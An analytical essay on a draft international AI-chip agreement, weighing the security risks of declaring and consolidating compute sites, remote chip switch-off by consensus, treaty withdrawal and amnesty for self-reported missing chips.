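Small states would have particular reason to worry about who sees their declarations. Every 90 days, each member would send the technical body an updated register with the location, type and number of chips in its larger clusters, and how they are connected. The body would pass all of this to the United States and China, the countries best able to bomb or sabotage those sites.

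Consolidating chips in fewer places adds to the danger, and Scher and colleagues propose it partly because members could then disable the chips more easily if a state persisted in breaking the rules. This makes the threat against violators believable, but it also leaves compliant states exposed if the threat is misused. The article on consolidation doesn't forbid burial or air defence, so a government could still harden its declared sites. Doing so would weaken the enforcement that the draft relies on.

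In return, the draft lets members own AI chips, buy new ones and keep running existing AI systems. Members normally can't sell chips to countries outside the agreement. This fits Mueller's advice that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. The risk of losing chip supplies would matter more to the UAE than to China, which makes some of its own chips.

The draft also allows the Executive Council to switch off chips remotely when nobody can verify their use, which might reduce the need for bombing. The Council must act by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could legitimately switch off the other's chips alone.

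Past behaviour gives governments reason to doubt any rule that allows force only after an agreed finding. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a new Security Council resolution authorizing war, arguing that earlier resolutions were enough. A powerful state that has decided to attack can usually find some legal argument. The rule may still help when the attacker is less determined, because breaking it loses the attacker allies and gives officials who oppose the attack a reason to delay it.

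Countries can also leave agreements, as the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A country that left an AI agreement would no longer be bound by its promise not to attack, but it would still know where the other members' data centres were. A longer notice period would give those members more time to disperse or harden their compute. Inspectors could also keep detailed site plans under seal at the sites, so that a country leaving the agreement would have less information it could use to plan an attack.

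The promise of safety could also cover honest mistakes. An agreement could state that if a member reports its own missing chips and lets inspectors look for them, other members will not use force against it because of that report. This would encourage a government with poor records to come forward. It would also tempt a government that had deliberately hidden chips to report them as missing just before inspectors found them, so the protection would have to end once another member had raised a specific concern about those chips.
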